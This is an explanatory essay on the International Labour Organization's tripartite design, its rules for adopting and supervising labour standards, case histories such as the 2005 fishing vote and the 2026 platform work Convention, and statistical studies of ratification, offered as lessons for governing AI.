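# The International Labour Organization as a model for global AI governance

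## What the ILO is and what "tripartite" means

The International Labour Organization (ILO) is the United Nations agency that sets international standards for working conditions. It was founded in 1919 and has 187 member states. Governments, employers' organisations and workers' organisations all vote on the text of its treaties and on how it is run. This arrangement is called tripartism. Most international organisations give votes only to governments.

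Some proposals for governing advanced AI would give AI companies and civil society groups a formal place beside states in a new international body. No such body has a track record yet, so the evidence has to come from older institutions, and the ILO is the oldest in which states share power with non-state groups. Its lessons for AI governance depend largely on design details that a commission in Paris settled in under eight weeks in early 1919, and on why the commission's members chose them.

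### Why governments founded it

The economic case for international labour law is older than the First World War. A country that shortens the working day or bans child labour raises its own employers' costs, and its goods may become less competitive if other countries do nothing. According to *Before Versailles* by David Morse, who headed the ILO from 1948 to 1970, the industrialists Charles Hindley and Daniel Legrand called for labour treaties in the 1830s and 1840s because they saw that national laws would stall without international coordination.

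George Barnes, the British delegate who presented the plan for the ILO to the Paris Peace Conference, made the same point with less conviction. The minutes, *Preliminary Peace Conference, Protocol No. 4, Plenary Session of April 11, 1919* (Office of the Historian, US State Department, 1919), record that he told delegates that fear of low-wage competitors had sometimes delayed reform. He declined to say whether the fear had any basis, and remarked that high-wage America competed rather well. The preamble to the ILO's Constitution states without qualification that a nation that fails to adopt humane conditions is an obstacle to others that want to improve theirs.

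Worry about competition had produced only a few treaties before 1914. The war and the Russian Revolution moved governments to act in 1919. Trade unions had supported the war effort, and at wartime conferences in Leeds, Stockholm and Berne they demanded guarantees in return. According to *International Labour Organization* (2020), in the historical encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, one of the founders' aims was to prevent revolution, and the commission drafted quickly because revolutionaries were trying to set up soviet republics in Hungary and Bavaria.

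In *Engineering Social Peace*, Van Daele (2005) gives more of the credit to experts. Most of the people who designed the ILO already knew one another from pre-war networks, among them the International Association for Labour Legislation, a reformers' society founded in 1900. Its work had led to two treaties in 1906, one against white phosphorus in matches and one against night work for women. The two accounts are broadly compatible, since the reformers already had a design when the fear of revolution got it into a peace treaty.

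### Why employers and workers received votes

The American union leader Samuel Gompers chaired the Commission on International Labour Legislation, which had members from nine countries. The Commission argued in its report to the Peace Conference that employers and workers would trust the new organisation only if they could speak frankly in it, which they could not do as junior members of a national team. Every delegate would therefore vote individually, so a worker from France could vote against the French government.

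The number of votes for each group was harder to settle. The British and Belgian delegations wanted two votes for government and one each for employers and workers. They argued that the assembly would draft treaties that governments would have to take to their legislatures, where a treaty that most governments opposed would fail. The French, American, Italian and Cuban delegations wanted one vote for each group. They argued that workers would never trust an assembly in which governments and employers together could outvote them three to one.

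Emile Vandervelde, a Belgian socialist, added that giving governments half the votes would make it harder for employers to block treaties, which would need a two-thirds majority. If governments, employers and workers each held a third of the votes, the employers would need only one government delegate to block a treaty. If governments held half, the employers would hold a quarter and, on a full vote, would need the support of more than a sixth of the government delegates. Vandervelde was counting on democratic governments to side with labour more often than with business. The two-vote proposal passed narrowly.

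The Commission also had to decide whether treaties would bind the countries that were outvoted. France and Italy wanted countries to have to ratify whatever the assembly adopted, subject to an appeal to the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN. Most delegations thought governments would refuse to join on those terms, or would join and then leave. The United States had a further difficulty because its federal government could not make promises on labour law for its 48 states. In the end, each country stayed free to reject any treaty. Barnes, who admitted he had once had "a good deal more faith in penalties", now emphasised publicity.

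The founders thus gave employers and workers votes on the text of a treaty, but let each state decide whether to be bound by it. Governments would probably not have accepted those votes if the treaties had bound them automatically. Half a century later, accepting the Nobel Peace Prize for the ILO, Morse called tripartism the "most daring" innovation of the Peace Conference (De Vos, Anderson and Verhulp, *The International Labour Organisation and the Future of Work*, 2023).

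### The three organs

The International Labour Conference is the yearly assembly that adopts standards. Each member state sends four delegates: two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. The government nominates all four, but the consolidated Constitution of the ILO (2015) requires it to choose the employer and worker delegates in agreement with the country's "most representative" organisations of employers and workers. The Conference can refuse to seat a delegate whose nomination broke that rule. If a government sends an employer but no worker, the employer may speak but not vote, which gives governments a reason to send both. Delegates also bring many advisers. Four delegates from each of 187 states would make 748 people, but more than 5,700 attended the June 2026 session.

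The Governing Body, the ILO's executive, sets the Conference's agenda and appoints the Director-General. It has 28 government members, 14 employers and 14 workers, the same two-to-one-to-one ratio as in the national delegations. The employers' delegates at the Conference (the Employers' group) elect the employer members, and the workers' delegates (the Workers' group) elect the worker members. Ten of the government seats belong to the states "of chief industrial importance". In the early years, the League of Nations determined which states qualified by using an index that included length of railway track and horsepower used in industry, according to the notes in the Office of the Historian's *Chapter I.—Organisation (Art. 387 to 399)*.

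The International Labour Office is the ILO's secretariat, based in Geneva. It does research, prepares the documents for the Conference and helps governments draft laws. Its staff may not take instructions from any government or outside body.

### Conventions and Recommendations

ILO standards come in two main forms. A Convention is a treaty that binds only the countries that ratify it. A Recommendation gives guidance, and countries cannot ratify it. The distinction dates from 1919, when the Commission needed a form that a federal government like that of the United States could pass on to its states without promising that they would act on it. The Commission also expected some subjects to vary too much between countries for a single detailed rule.

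In May 2026 the International Court of Justice counted 192 ILO Conventions, 209 Recommendations and 6 protocols (*Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87*, 2026). The Conference adopted Convention No. 193 a month later. Protocols add to existing Conventions, and states can ratify them too. The ILO treats ten of the Conventions as "fundamental" because they cover principles that every member must respect, even if it has not ratified those Conventions.

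The balance between Conventions and Recommendations has been disputed. Jakovleski, Jerbi and Biersteker, in *The ILO's Role in Global Governance*, describe how Michel Hansenne, Director-General in the 1990s, pressed for Recommendations that would stand on their own instead of filling in the details of a Convention. Workers' organisations preferred Conventions, even though fewer and fewer states were ratifying them. In roughly the two decades after 1998, the ILO adopted nine Conventions and protocols and 17 Recommendations, and more than half of the Recommendations stood alone.

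### One standard from proposal to complaint

Convention No. 193 covers people who find work through digital platforms, such as app-based drivers and couriers. It illustrates the steps a standard goes through.

The process starts when the Governing Body puts a topic on the Conference's agenda. The Office then compiles a report, and the Conference usually discusses the topic at two consecutive sessions (UN Today, *How are international labour standards born*). For platform work, the 2025 session decided to develop a new standard and the 2026 session adopted it (Co-op News, *International Labour Conference adopts first convention on decent work*). The final vote on 12 June 2026 was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions (Human Rights Watch, *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work*, 2026). The text covers pay, safety, social security and who counts as an employee. It also requires transparency about the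 automated systems that assign and end work, and a way to have their decisions reviewed (ILO, *International Labour Conference ends with adoption of the first Convention*, 2026).

The vote did not bind any state. Each member now has a year, or 18 months in exceptional circumstances (until December 2027), to put the Convention before the authority that can act on it, usually a parliament. If the authority agrees, the government ratifies the Convention and it becomes binding on that country. If not, the government only has to report to the ILO from time to time on its law and practice and on what is preventing ratification.

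A state that ratifies a Convention must report regularly on how it applies the Convention. The Committee of Experts, a panel of 20 independent jurists, reads these reports along with comments from unions and employers' associations. The Committee on Standards, a tripartite committee of the Conference, then discusses some of the problems in public. In June 2026 it examined 23 country cases.

Employers and workers can also start proceedings against a state. Under Articles 24 to 26 of the ILO's *Constitution of the International Labour Organisation* (1919), any union or employers' association can make a "representation" that a state is failing to observe a Convention it has ratified. Another state that has ratified the same Convention, or any delegate to the Conference, including a single worker or employer delegate, can take the more serious step of filing a complaint. The Governing Body may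 respond by appointing a commission of inquiry, the ILO's highest form of investigation. If the state ignores the commission's recommendations, Article 33 allows the Conference to act against it.

Employers and workers therefore have a formal role in setting the agenda, adopting the text and supervising how it is applied, but they have no vote on ratification, which decides whether a country is bound by it.

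### Tripartism and looser forms of participation

People who propose new AI institutions often speak of "multistakeholder" governance, which covers any body that gives companies, civil society or other non-state groups a formal role. Tripartism is an unusually strict version of it. The ILO's Constitution names the groups that take part, so others cannot join just by attending. It also gives those groups votes that neither a chairperson nor a majority of governments can withdraw. The groups are organisations with members. A union delegate speaks for people who pay dues and, at least where unions are free, can choose other leaders. Many advocacy groups have donors and staff but no such members.

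Looser arrangements lack one or more of these features. A body may invite comments on a draft, give a company or charity an advisory seat, or hold an open forum. Participants may have influence, sometimes a good deal, but those in charge are free to disregard their views.

The ILO also uses the looser forms of participation, for everyone outside the three groups. Other international organisations can take part in its deliberations and technical experts can join its committees, but neither can vote. The ILO can consult non-governmental organisations. The International Cooperative Alliance, which represents cooperatives, has no delegates of its own at the Conference, but it has general consultative status and filed arguments in the right-to-strike case at the International Court of Justice.

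Jakovleski and colleagues think this split exists because governments, unions and employers hold privileged positions under the 1919 rules, so they tolerate new partners in peripheral roles but resist changes to the voting structure. The ILO has signed dozens of partnership agreements with other international organisations, but the same three groups still hold all the votes. Jakovleski and colleagues conclude that the ILO needs formal reform, partly because of doubts about how many of the world's workers and firms these groups represent. If a new AI body wrote its groups' votes into its constitution, it would protect those groups but also make a poor choice of groups very hard to correct.

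### The evidence and its limits

Nobody can measure the effect of tripartism directly, because there is no otherwise identical organization in which only governments vote. There are several kinds of indirect evidence, some much better than others.

The rules and voting records show which coalitions can pass a standard and how often a group loses, but they show little of the bargaining before the vote. A vote of 406 to 8 may reflect wide agreement, or negotiators may have already softened the text until few people objected.

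Ratification statistics cover many countries over many decades, and they can show whether working conditions are better in states that ratify. It is harder to establish that ratification causes any difference, since a state may ratify a Convention because it already complies. Even if ratification clearly improved conditions, that would not prove that the employers' and workers' votes were responsible.

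Enforcement cases show how far the ILO can push a government that refuses to cooperate, but they cover only the worst disputes. They leave out governments that quietly changed a law after a critical comment from the Committee of Experts. Evidence is also limited on capture, where an interest controls the seats of a group that should be independent of it. Records of nominations and funding can show who fills a seat and who pays, but researchers usually have to infer what influence came with the money or the appointment.

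In 2012, a dispute between employers and workers over whether Convention No. 87 protects the right to strike stopped the Committee on Standards from hearing any cases that year. The dispute is unusually well documented, but a single episode shows only that tripartism can break down in this way, not how often it will. Other international bodies that seat companies or civil society provide more cases and help in judging whether votes matter more than advisory seats. However, they also differ from the ILO in subject, age and membership, so comparing them with the ILO can't isolate the effect of a vote.

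## How the ILO adopts standards: its rules and voting records

Governments hold half the votes in the Governing Body, which chooses the topic of a new standard, and in the full Conference (the plenary), which adopts it. They hold only a third of the votes in the Conference committee that negotiates the wording before the plenary votes.

### Choosing the topic

Article 14 of the ILO Constitution allows any government, any representative employers' or workers' organisation and any public international organisation to suggest a topic, but few do. *Decision-Making on ILO Conventions and Recommendations* (Boockmann, 2000) cites figures from the 1990s that attribute about 80% of proposals to the Office and about 20% to members of the Governing Body. In a 1997 report, the Director-General complained that the ILO chose its subjects "in a rather random way".

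The Governing Body usually settles the Conference's agenda two years ahead, by consensus. If its members can't agree, they rank the proposals and vote on shorter and shorter lists until one gets a majority. Under Article 16 a government can object to a topic, but the Conference can overrule the objection by a two-thirds majority. The Conference can also add a topic by the same majority. From 1960 to the late 1990s it never voted on a new topic.

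This stage leaves very little public record. When Boockmann wrote, the ILO did not publish how Governing Body members voted, and a topic they drop never reaches the Conference's records. Some of the Conference's high pass rate must come from this screening, though nobody can say how much. The custom of deciding by consensus probably also gives the 14 employer members more influence over the agenda than their quarter of the votes would.

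### Negotiating the text

The Office sends governments its report on existing law and practice, with a questionnaire, at least 18 months before the Conference meets. Governments have to consult employers and unions before they reply. The Office turns the replies into draft conclusions, and a tripartite committee debates these at the first of two Conference sessions. Over the following year the Office drafts the standard and collects comments on it, and at the second session another committee goes through it point by point. The Conference's rules of procedure, called the Standing Orders, let the Governing Body cut this to a single session in urgent cases. Only five of the standards adopted between 1960 and 1997 were adopted after a single session.

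Committees decide by simple majority. Article 65 of the Standing Orders (as numbered in 2000) weights the votes so that governments, employers and workers each have a third of the total. If all the employers oppose an amendment, the workers can still pass it by voting together and winning slightly more than half of the government vote. If employers and workers all vote the same way, they can outvote all the governments.

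These rules can affect whether a standard becomes a Convention or a Recommendation. In 1983, when a committee was working on a planned Recommendation on vocational rehabilitation, the Workers' group moved to make it a Convention. The motion failed on a show of hands, but the workers demanded a recorded vote and won narrowly. In 1987 the Conference tightened the rule, so a committee that receives only a draft Recommendation now needs a two-thirds majority to propose a Convention.

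Boockmann counted 3,026 votes in the 125 committees that negotiated non-maritime standards between 1960 and 1997, or about 24 per committee. A 1963 committee on hygiene in shops and offices voted 105 times, while nine committees never voted. Votes had become much less common by the late 1990s, but there was no steady trend towards consensus over the period.

A low count is hard to interpret, because delegates who expect to lose may not ask for a vote. Much of the bargaining also happens outside formal meetings. A South African employer who was vice-chair of the 1998 committee on child labour described "deal-making in the corridors and coffee shops". These deals had often helped prepare for a vote. The vice-chair thought that a committee seeking consensus had to include many more interests in them, and could only do so off the record.

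The plenary rarely reopens what a committee has agreed. In 74 discussions of committee reports between 1973 and 1997, it held only 22 votes, not counting final votes on whole texts.

### The two-thirds vote

Under Article 19(2) of the Constitution, a Convention or Recommendation needs two-thirds of the votes cast in the plenary. If all 748 possible delegates attended and voted for or against, a standard would need 499 votes.

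| Who votes in favour (everyone else votes against) | Votes in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All government delegates | 374 | Fails |
| All employer and worker delegates | 374 | Fails |
| All government delegates and one of the other two groups | 561 | Passes |
| All worker delegates and 312 government delegates | 499 | Passes |
| All worker delegates and 311 government delegates | 498 | Fails |

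Even unanimous governments therefore cannot adopt a standard without some employer or worker votes. A united Employers' group has 187 votes and needs 250 to block a standard, so it must win 63 government votes. If each government's two delegates vote together, those votes must come from 32 of the 187 states. Vandervelde argued for this requirement in 1919.

If a Convention fails at the final vote, Article 21 allows the states that want it to agree to it among themselves. No Convention failed between 1960 and 1997, so states had no occasion to use Article 21 in that period.

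In practice, not every delegate votes. On the platform work Convention in June 2026, 450 delegates voted or declared an abstention, about 60% of the theoretical maximum of 748.

### The quorum and the 2005 fishing vote

Low turnout can void a vote, because Article 17(3) requires the votes cast to total at least half the number of delegates attending the Conference. Article 20 of the Standing Orders (as numbered in 2000) counts only votes for and against, so a "no" vote helps to reach this quorum but an abstention does not.

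Abstaining would be a weak tactic with full attendance and everyone in the hall. The quorum would be 374, so 375 delegates would have to abstain, equal to the whole Employers' group plus 188 government delegates. Abstaining becomes much more effective when many registered delegates don't vote.

In June 2005, the Conference voted on a Convention on work in fishing. The committee had agreed the text without voting, and its reporter told the plenary to expect unanimity. The count was 288 in favour and 8 against, according to *A lost opportunity* (2005) by ICSF, a non-governmental organisation that supports fishworkers and wanted the Convention. The total of 296 was one short of the quorum, so the vote was void.

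A further 139 delegates abstained, including the Employers' group, according to Brightmine's *International*, a report on the session for human resources managers. The Convention failed for lack of a quorum, although 97% of those who voted for or against it were in favour. Brightmine attributes the failure to the two-thirds rule and says 290 votes were needed, but 290 is two-thirds of 435, a total that includes abstentions, which do not count as votes cast.

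A quorum of 297 implies that about 594 delegates attended, so roughly 160 of them neither voted nor declared an abstention. They contributed about as much to the missed quorum as the 139 delegates who declared abstentions. If one of the abstainers had voted "no" instead, the vote would have been valid and the Convention would have passed by 288 to 9. If all 139 had voted "no", it would have failed by two votes.

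The employers' spokesperson, who came from Ghana's industrial fishing fleet, argued that the text was too prescriptive for small boats in developing countries. ICSF points out that 58 developing-country governments voted for the text and only 25 abstained. But China, India, Indonesia, Japan and the United States all abstained. Japan objected to the strict rules on crew accommodation and to how the text converted vessel length into tonnage.

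The Conference tried again in 2007, after the Employers' and Workers' groups had agreed on a package of changes following a round table in December 2006. Mathew (2007), in *Work in Fishing Convention*, reports that the committee kept most of the 2005 text but relaxed the tonnage figures, as Japan wanted. It also let countries with weak infrastructure phase in some duties on smaller vessels, such as medical certificates and written work agreements, without setting a deadline. The new text passed by 437 votes to 2, with 22 abstentions. Twenty governments that had abstained in 2005 voted for it. The 2005 abstentions had delayed the Convention by two years, and those who abstained got a looser text.

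In 1986 the Conference approved an amendment to the Constitution that would count abstentions towards the quorum. Workers' delegates had proposed it to make tactical abstentions harder. But amendments need ratification by two-thirds of the member states, and this one was not in force in 2005. The consolidated Constitution, which includes changes up to 2015, still contains the old rule.

### Who votes against

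Employers are the main opponents of new Conventions. Boockmann found that in final votes between 1960 and 1997, worker delegates almost never voted against a Convention and government delegates rarely did, but employers cast roughly 10% of their votes against. Employers also abstained more often than either other group. Two studies from the 1960s, by Haas and Landelius, had found that the Workers' group was much more cohesive than the other two.

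The "no" votes were concentrated on working conditions, such as part-time work, and to a lesser extent on employment policy, with few on health and safety or basic human rights. From the 1960s to the 1980s, about 90% of delegates who voted or declared an abstention supported the average Convention. Support fell to 80% in the 1990s, while the share voting against rose to 5%. Boockmann traces the rise in "no" votes to two Conventions, one on part-time work and one on protecting workers' claims when an employer becomes insolvent.

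Some of this unity may not have been voluntary. The Conference records final votes by name, and its rules forbid a secret ballot on any decision that needs a two-thirds majority. A union or employer delegate from an authoritarian state therefore votes knowing that the government can check how they voted. No delegate from the Eastern bloc voted against a Convention between 1960 and 1989.

Most Conventions passed with far more votes than they needed. The two-thirds rule still matters, because everyone in a committee knows that a group that holds out for too long can be outvoted. Boockmann suggests that the formal rules may work mainly through this threat.

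### The platform work Convention

Convention No. 193 is the ILO's first Convention with explicit rights concerning automated systems at work, and its adoption was difficult. The Governing Body put the topic on the agenda in March 2023. The Office sent out its questionnaire in January 2024 and published its proposed conclusions in February 2025, according to slides from ITCILO, the ILO's training centre. The first committee met in June 2025.

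The employers resisted a binding treaty. According to *Is This a Giant Leap in the Making* (2025), by CICOPA, an international organisation of worker cooperatives that took part, the Employers' group said that the ILO should guide national lawmakers, not legislate for them. The World Employment Confederation, a business group, warned in *International Labour Conference 2025* (2025) that a new standard could become redundant or contradict countries' existing rules. Supporters also disagreed about the level of detail. The European Trade Union Confederation's guide to the August 2025 draft (ETUC, 2025) acknowledged that some members wanted less.

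The committee chose a binding Convention, with a Recommendation to supplement it, by 1,480 votes to 1,064. Votes are weighted, so the totals far exceed the roughly 450 people taking part. *Our Struggle Pays Off* (2025), by the domestic workers' federation IDWF, reports that the winning side was the Workers' group and a majority of governments. Its 58% of the vote was enough in a committee but would have failed in the plenary. After 26 sittings, the committee still left 67 numbered paragraphs for the following year.

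In June 2026, 406 delegates voted for the finished Convention, or 98% of the votes cast. Another 44 voted against it or declared an abstention, and several of these represented governments. The Employers' group therefore can't have opposed it as a bloc, unless most of its members did not vote.

The journalist Olivia Le Poidevin reported that the United States and New Zealand still voted against, and that Britain and India abstained. The American representative said that "overly rigid rules hinder innovation" and harm the workers they are supposed to help. China, Japan, Germany and France voted in favour.

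The final vote count doesn't show how the employers and workers reached agreement. The best account is *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* by De Stefano (2026), a labour lawyer who advised the Workers' group during the negotiations. Several of the most disputed articles came out of closed-door talks between the employers' and workers' spokespersons, held in front of the committee's chair. These included the articles on the responsible use of automated systems, on explanations and reviews of automated decisions, and on account suspensions. As a result, governments had fewer chances to put their views on record, and courts will have less negotiating history to draw on when they interpret these articles.

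#### What it requires on automated management

A state that ratifies the Convention must require platforms to tell workers, before they start, whether automated systems will monitor them, evaluate them or generate decisions about their work. Platforms must also say how far these systems affect working conditions or access to work. Workers' representatives have a right to the same information.

Article 15 lets a worker ask for a written explanation of a significant automated decision that harms their working arrangements and access to work. The worker can ask for a review if the decision withholds pay, suspends or deactivates an account, or ends the engagement. Other articles limit how platforms may process workers' data and ban suspensions on discriminatory or otherwise unlawful grounds. These rights cover self-employed workers as well as employees, although states may take employment status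 into account when applying Article 15.

#### What the compromise weakened

The wording leaves states a lot of discretion. Workers are entitled to a review only "as appropriate", and Article 15 does not define the "appropriate human involvement" that platforms must have. De Stefano argues that a real review needs a person who can examine the facts and reverse the decision. That reading is sensible, but a government could defend a weaker one. Under Article 14, states are to ensure "responsible use" of automated systems, consistent with fundamental rights at work, but the article gives no procedure for doing so.

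De Stefano had earlier written a draft Convention at the request of the International Trade Union Confederation. It provided for consultation, collective bargaining and impact assessments on automated systems, as well as information, explanation and review. The final Convention's articles on automated systems expressly require only information, explanation and review. The committee amended a different text, so the comparison shows what unions hoped for and did not get, but not necessarily what employers removed.

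Other provisions contain similar compromises. States that have a minimum wage must guarantee it to platform workers who are employees, but need only "give consideration" to extending it to the self-employed. The law of the country where the work takes place should "preferably" govern the contract. Article 2 of the ILO's *Convention concerning Decent Work in the Platform Economy* (2026) also lets a state exclude "limited categories" of platforms or workers if there are substantial special problems. The state must first consult employers' and workers' organisations, then report its reasons to the ILO.

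The Recommendation, which was meant to give more detailed guidance, was not ready. The committee ran out of time, according to The Online Citizen's *ILO adopts landmark convention on decent work in the platform economy* (2026). For now, governments have to work out for themselves what "appropriate" means.

The employers lost on two large points. The standard is a binding Convention, and it covers the self-employed. In exchange, its duties are loose enough that most employers who voted could apparently accept them.

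### Guidance on AI in factories

The Convention applies only to digital labour platforms. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights*, a legal blog post, argues that the risks of automated management also exist in other sectors. Much the same kind of software may set schedules and performance scores for a factory worker and a courier, but the Convention gives the factory worker no right to an explanation.

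The ILO has so far produced only guidance on AI in factories. On 17 April 2026, representatives of governments, employers and unions from 54 countries adopted conclusions on AI in manufacturing, a sector with almost 500 million workers. They recommended training, attention to health and safety, and negotiation between employers and workers over how companies introduce AI. They also called for conditions in which firms can use AI to raise productivity. The ILO planned to submit the conclusions to its Governing Body in November 2026 for approval to distribute them.

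The meeting took five days, while the platform Convention (No. 193) took more than three years. The meeting was faster partly because its conclusions are not binding. States cannot ratify them, so they create no treaty obligations, and nobody can file a complaint against a state for ignoring them. Employers therefore had far less reason to fight over each word than they did with the Convention. For the same reason, the agreement among all three groups is weak evidence that they could agree on a binding rule about AI in factories.

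### Revising and withdrawing old standards

The Conference usually revises an old Convention by writing a new one, through the same two-session procedure. Once the new Convention comes into force, the old one often closes to further ratifications. States that ratified the old version stay bound by it until they ratify the replacement or formally withdraw, so the two versions can be in force in different countries at the same time. By 1999 the ILO had revised 54 of its 182 Conventions, at least in part.

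Updating old standards can take decades. The 2007 fishing Convention replaced four earlier ones, all more than 40 years old. A Governing Body working party set up in 1974 began sorting standards by whether they were still useful, and classed 63 Conventions and 81 Recommendations as outdated. The Governing Body can also "shelve" a Convention, after which the ILO stops encouraging states to ratify it, but its legal force does not change.

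Getting rid of a Convention entirely was even harder. The Conference could withdraw one that had never come into force, and in 2000 it had five of these on its agenda, all from before the Second World War. It had no power to abolish a Convention that was in force, however obsolete. In 1997 it approved a constitutional amendment to allow this, but it took effect only 18 years later, on 8 October 2015, according to the ILO's edition of the Constitution. Article 19(9) now allows the Conference to abolish a Convention by a two-thirds vote if the Governing Body proposes it and the Convention no longer serves a useful purpose.

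The Office foresaw that this pace would be a problem for platform work. *The role of technology in shaping treaty-making practice*, which the ILO submitted to the UN before the negotiations began, mentioned a proposal for a faster and simpler way to amend the new standards as technology changed. Amending them the ordinary way would probably take about as long as adopting the original Convention, which took 39 months from the agenda decision to the final vote.

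## Ratification and its effects: the statistical studies

Ratification, the step that makes a Convention binding on a state, has been slow and uneven. Researchers now know a fair amount about which states ratify, but much less about whether ratification changes how those states treat workers.

### What a state must do after adoption

The duty to put a new Convention before the national authority within 12 to 18 months is light. The government does not have to recommend ratification, and the authority can refuse it or do nothing. If the authority does not consent, "no further obligation shall rest upon the Member" under Article 19, as quoted by the International Labour Office, except to report when the Governing Body asks. In a federal country, the federal government may decide that a Convention is a matter for the states or provinces, but it must then arrange for them to consider it within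 the same 18 months.

The ILO's founders considered a British proposal under which each state's ratification would have followed automatically within a year unless its legislature rejected the Convention (Baccini and Koenig-Archibugi 2011, *Why do states commit to international labour standards?*). Under the rule they adopted instead, a parliament that does nothing has in effect declined the Convention.

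A vote in favour at the Conference therefore commits a government to little. India's Ministry of Labour and Employment says that India has generally voted for Conventions while reserving its position on ratifying them.

The ILO tries to close the gap by persuasion. According to *Normative Webinar* (2025), a set of slides from the ILO's standards department, the Committee of Experts will prepare surveys in 2027, 2028 and 2029 that ask governments what is preventing or delaying ratification of selected up-to-date Conventions. The first survey includes the 2007 fishing Convention. The Office also writes to governments still bound by outdated Conventions to urge them to ratify the modern ones. The ILO linked its campaigns to 32 ratifications between October 2024 and December 2025, half of the total. The slides do not show how many of those governments would have ratified anyway.

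### How many states ratify

Ratification ranges from universal to almost nonexistent:

| Convention | Adopted | Ratifications | Share of 187 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 182, worst forms of child labour | 1999 | 187 | 100% |
| No. 87, freedom of association | 1948 | 158 | 84% |
| No. 190, violence and harassment | 2019 | 58 | 31% |
| No. 158, termination of employment | 1982 | 37 | 20% |
| No. 157, maintenance of social security rights | 1982 | 4 | 2% |

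The figure for Convention No. 190 comes from Tilo (2026), *ILO urges member states to ratify Violence and Harassment Convention*, and the figure for No. 158 comes from the ILO's 2025 slides.

The differences probably stem largely from what each Convention requires of a government. No. 182 covers practices such as child slavery, which hardly any government defends in public. No. 87 limits a government's control over unions, and employers and workers have long disagreed over whether it protects the right to strike. No. 157 requires governments to coordinate their social insurance systems for people who move between countries, which takes a lot of administrative work and brings little political reward.

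### The United States, China and India

A count of ratifications gives every state the same weight, so 158 out of 187 overstates the reach of Convention No. 87. The three most populous countries, India, China and the United States, have not ratified it. They are also absent from *The Violence and Harassment Convention No. 190 (2019) has been ratified* (2025), a list of ratifying states compiled by NTUC Phl, a Philippine union centre. A count would be even more misleading for a treaty on frontier AI, because the United States and China are home to most of the companies it would need to cover.

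The United States has a permanent seat on the Governing Body but has ratified only 14 of 189 Conventions, according to Weissbrodt and Mason's *Compliance of the United States with International Labor Law*. Only two of the 14 are fundamental Conventions: No. 105, on the abolition of forced labour, and No. 182. Part of the reason is that a ratified treaty has the force of law in the United States, and the Congressional Research Service (2015) reports that an official advisory panel found conflicts between federal or state law and five of what were then eight fundamental Conventions.

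The US Department of Labor maintains that American law and practice "meet or exceed many ILO conventions". Weissbrodt and Mason call this self-serving and see significant reasons to doubt it. Either way, the American record fits poorly with the view that ratification is an empty gesture, because a government that held this view would have little reason to avoid ratifying conventions that conflict with its laws.

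China had ratified 28 Conventions by August 2022, according to ILO (2022). Seven were fundamental, including the two forced labour Conventions it ratified that month. Four months earlier, Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *ILO welcomes China’s move towards the ratification of two forced labour Conventions* (2022) had given the expected number as six. The total was higher because the ILO added two safety Conventions to the fundamental list in June 2022, one of which China had already ratified. China had not ratified No. 87 or No. 98, the collective bargaining Convention.

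India's labour ministry lists 47 ratifications, including six of the original eight fundamental Conventions. The two missing are again Nos. 87 and 98. The ministry considers this record much better than that of many other countries, which is true by number of ratifications. The total doesn't show, however, that China and India have both chosen to ratify Conventions on child labour, forced labour and discrimination while leaving out the two that would strengthen independent unions.

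### Estimating the chance of ratification

Most statistical work on ratification uses hazard-rate analysis, a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients survive. Here, researchers use it to study how long countries take to ratify. For each year, they estimate the hazard rate, which is the chance that a country that has not yet ratified will do so that year.

Unlike a simple average of how long ratification takes, the method includes countries that had not ratified when the data ended. Leaving them out would make ratification look faster than it is. The method also allows the explanatory factors to change from year to year, for example when a left-wing party wins an election.

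In the most common version, the Cox proportional hazards model, each factor multiplies a baseline chance:

hazard in year t = baseline hazard in year t × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

The x's are the factors, such as income or the number of neighbours that have ratified, and the model estimates the b's. If exp(b) for a factor equals 2, a one-unit increase in that factor doubles the yearly chance of ratification.

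*The ratification of ILO conventions* (Boockmann 2001) estimates that the probability of a country ratifying a Convention within ten years of its adoption was about 13% for Conventions adopted between 1975 and 1995. At that rate, about 24 of today's 187 members would ratify each Convention within ten years. If the yearly chance were constant, it would be about 1.4%, and a factor that doubled it would raise the ten-year probability only to about 24%. Convention No. 190 is far above this average, since 31% of members have ratified it in less than seven and a half years.

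Boockmann found that ratification in industrialised countries depended on domestic politics, including the government's preferences and the strength of left-wing parties in parliament. In developing countries, the economic cost of ratifying had a significant effect. Boockmann found no evidence that external pressure made countries more likely to ratify. In industrialised countries, the estimated probability of ratification fell clearly over the last two decades of the study period.

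### Legal systems and peer countries

Chau and Kanbur (2001), in *The Adoption of International Labor Standards Conventions*, applied a Cox model to 97 countries from 1950 to 1992. They studied four fundamental Conventions: No. 98 on collective bargaining, No. 105 on forced labour, No. 111 on discrimination and No. 138 on the minimum working age. For former colonies that became independent after a Convention's adoption, they counted the time to ratification from the date of independence.

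About half of developing countries had ratified Convention No. 105 within three years. Nos. 98 and 111 took about ten years to reach that share, and No. 138 had not reached it after 20.

Legal tradition helped to predict ratification, but income per person, openness to trade, education, urbanisation and political freedom had almost no predictive value. Countries with Scandinavian legal systems were more likely to ratify all four Conventions in all but one version of the model, and countries with socialist legal systems were less likely to. French-based legal systems made ratification more likely only for Nos. 111 and 138. British and German systems had no clear effect.

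Chau and Kanbur found that a country was more likely to ratify Nos. 98 and 105 if more of its peers already had, although each additional peer made less difference than the one before. This held whether they grouped countries by region, level of development or main type of export, and it was not just a result of ratifications accumulating over time. They found no peer effect for Nos. 111 and 138, and could not explain why the Conventions differed.

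#### What ratification reveals about actual standards

Chau and Kanbur also asked whether ratification is a sign of better working conditions. They modeled a government's choice and examined what the pattern of ratifications implied about that choice, but did not measure working conditions directly.

In the model, each country has a "natural" labour standard, s, which it would choose if there were no international rules. A Convention asks for a higher standard, ŝ. A country that falls short pays a price, such as criticism from other states, and the price is higher if it has ratified. Ratifying also brings a fixed benefit, B, such as technical assistance. The country ratifies if

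B > δ(ŝ − s)² / [(1 + θ)² − δ²]

Here θ is the average cost of falling short, and δ reflects how much ratification adds to that cost. The gap between the country's natural standard and the Convention's is squared, so countries already close to the Convention's standard ratify much more readily. If ratification adds no cost, δ and the right-hand side are both zero, and only B matters.

Chau and Kanbur treat the benefit of ratifying as random. If ratification were costless, a country's characteristics would therefore not predict whether it ratifies. Since legal tradition and the decisions of peer countries do predict it, they conclude that ratification has costs and that a country that ratifies will have higher standards than it otherwise would.

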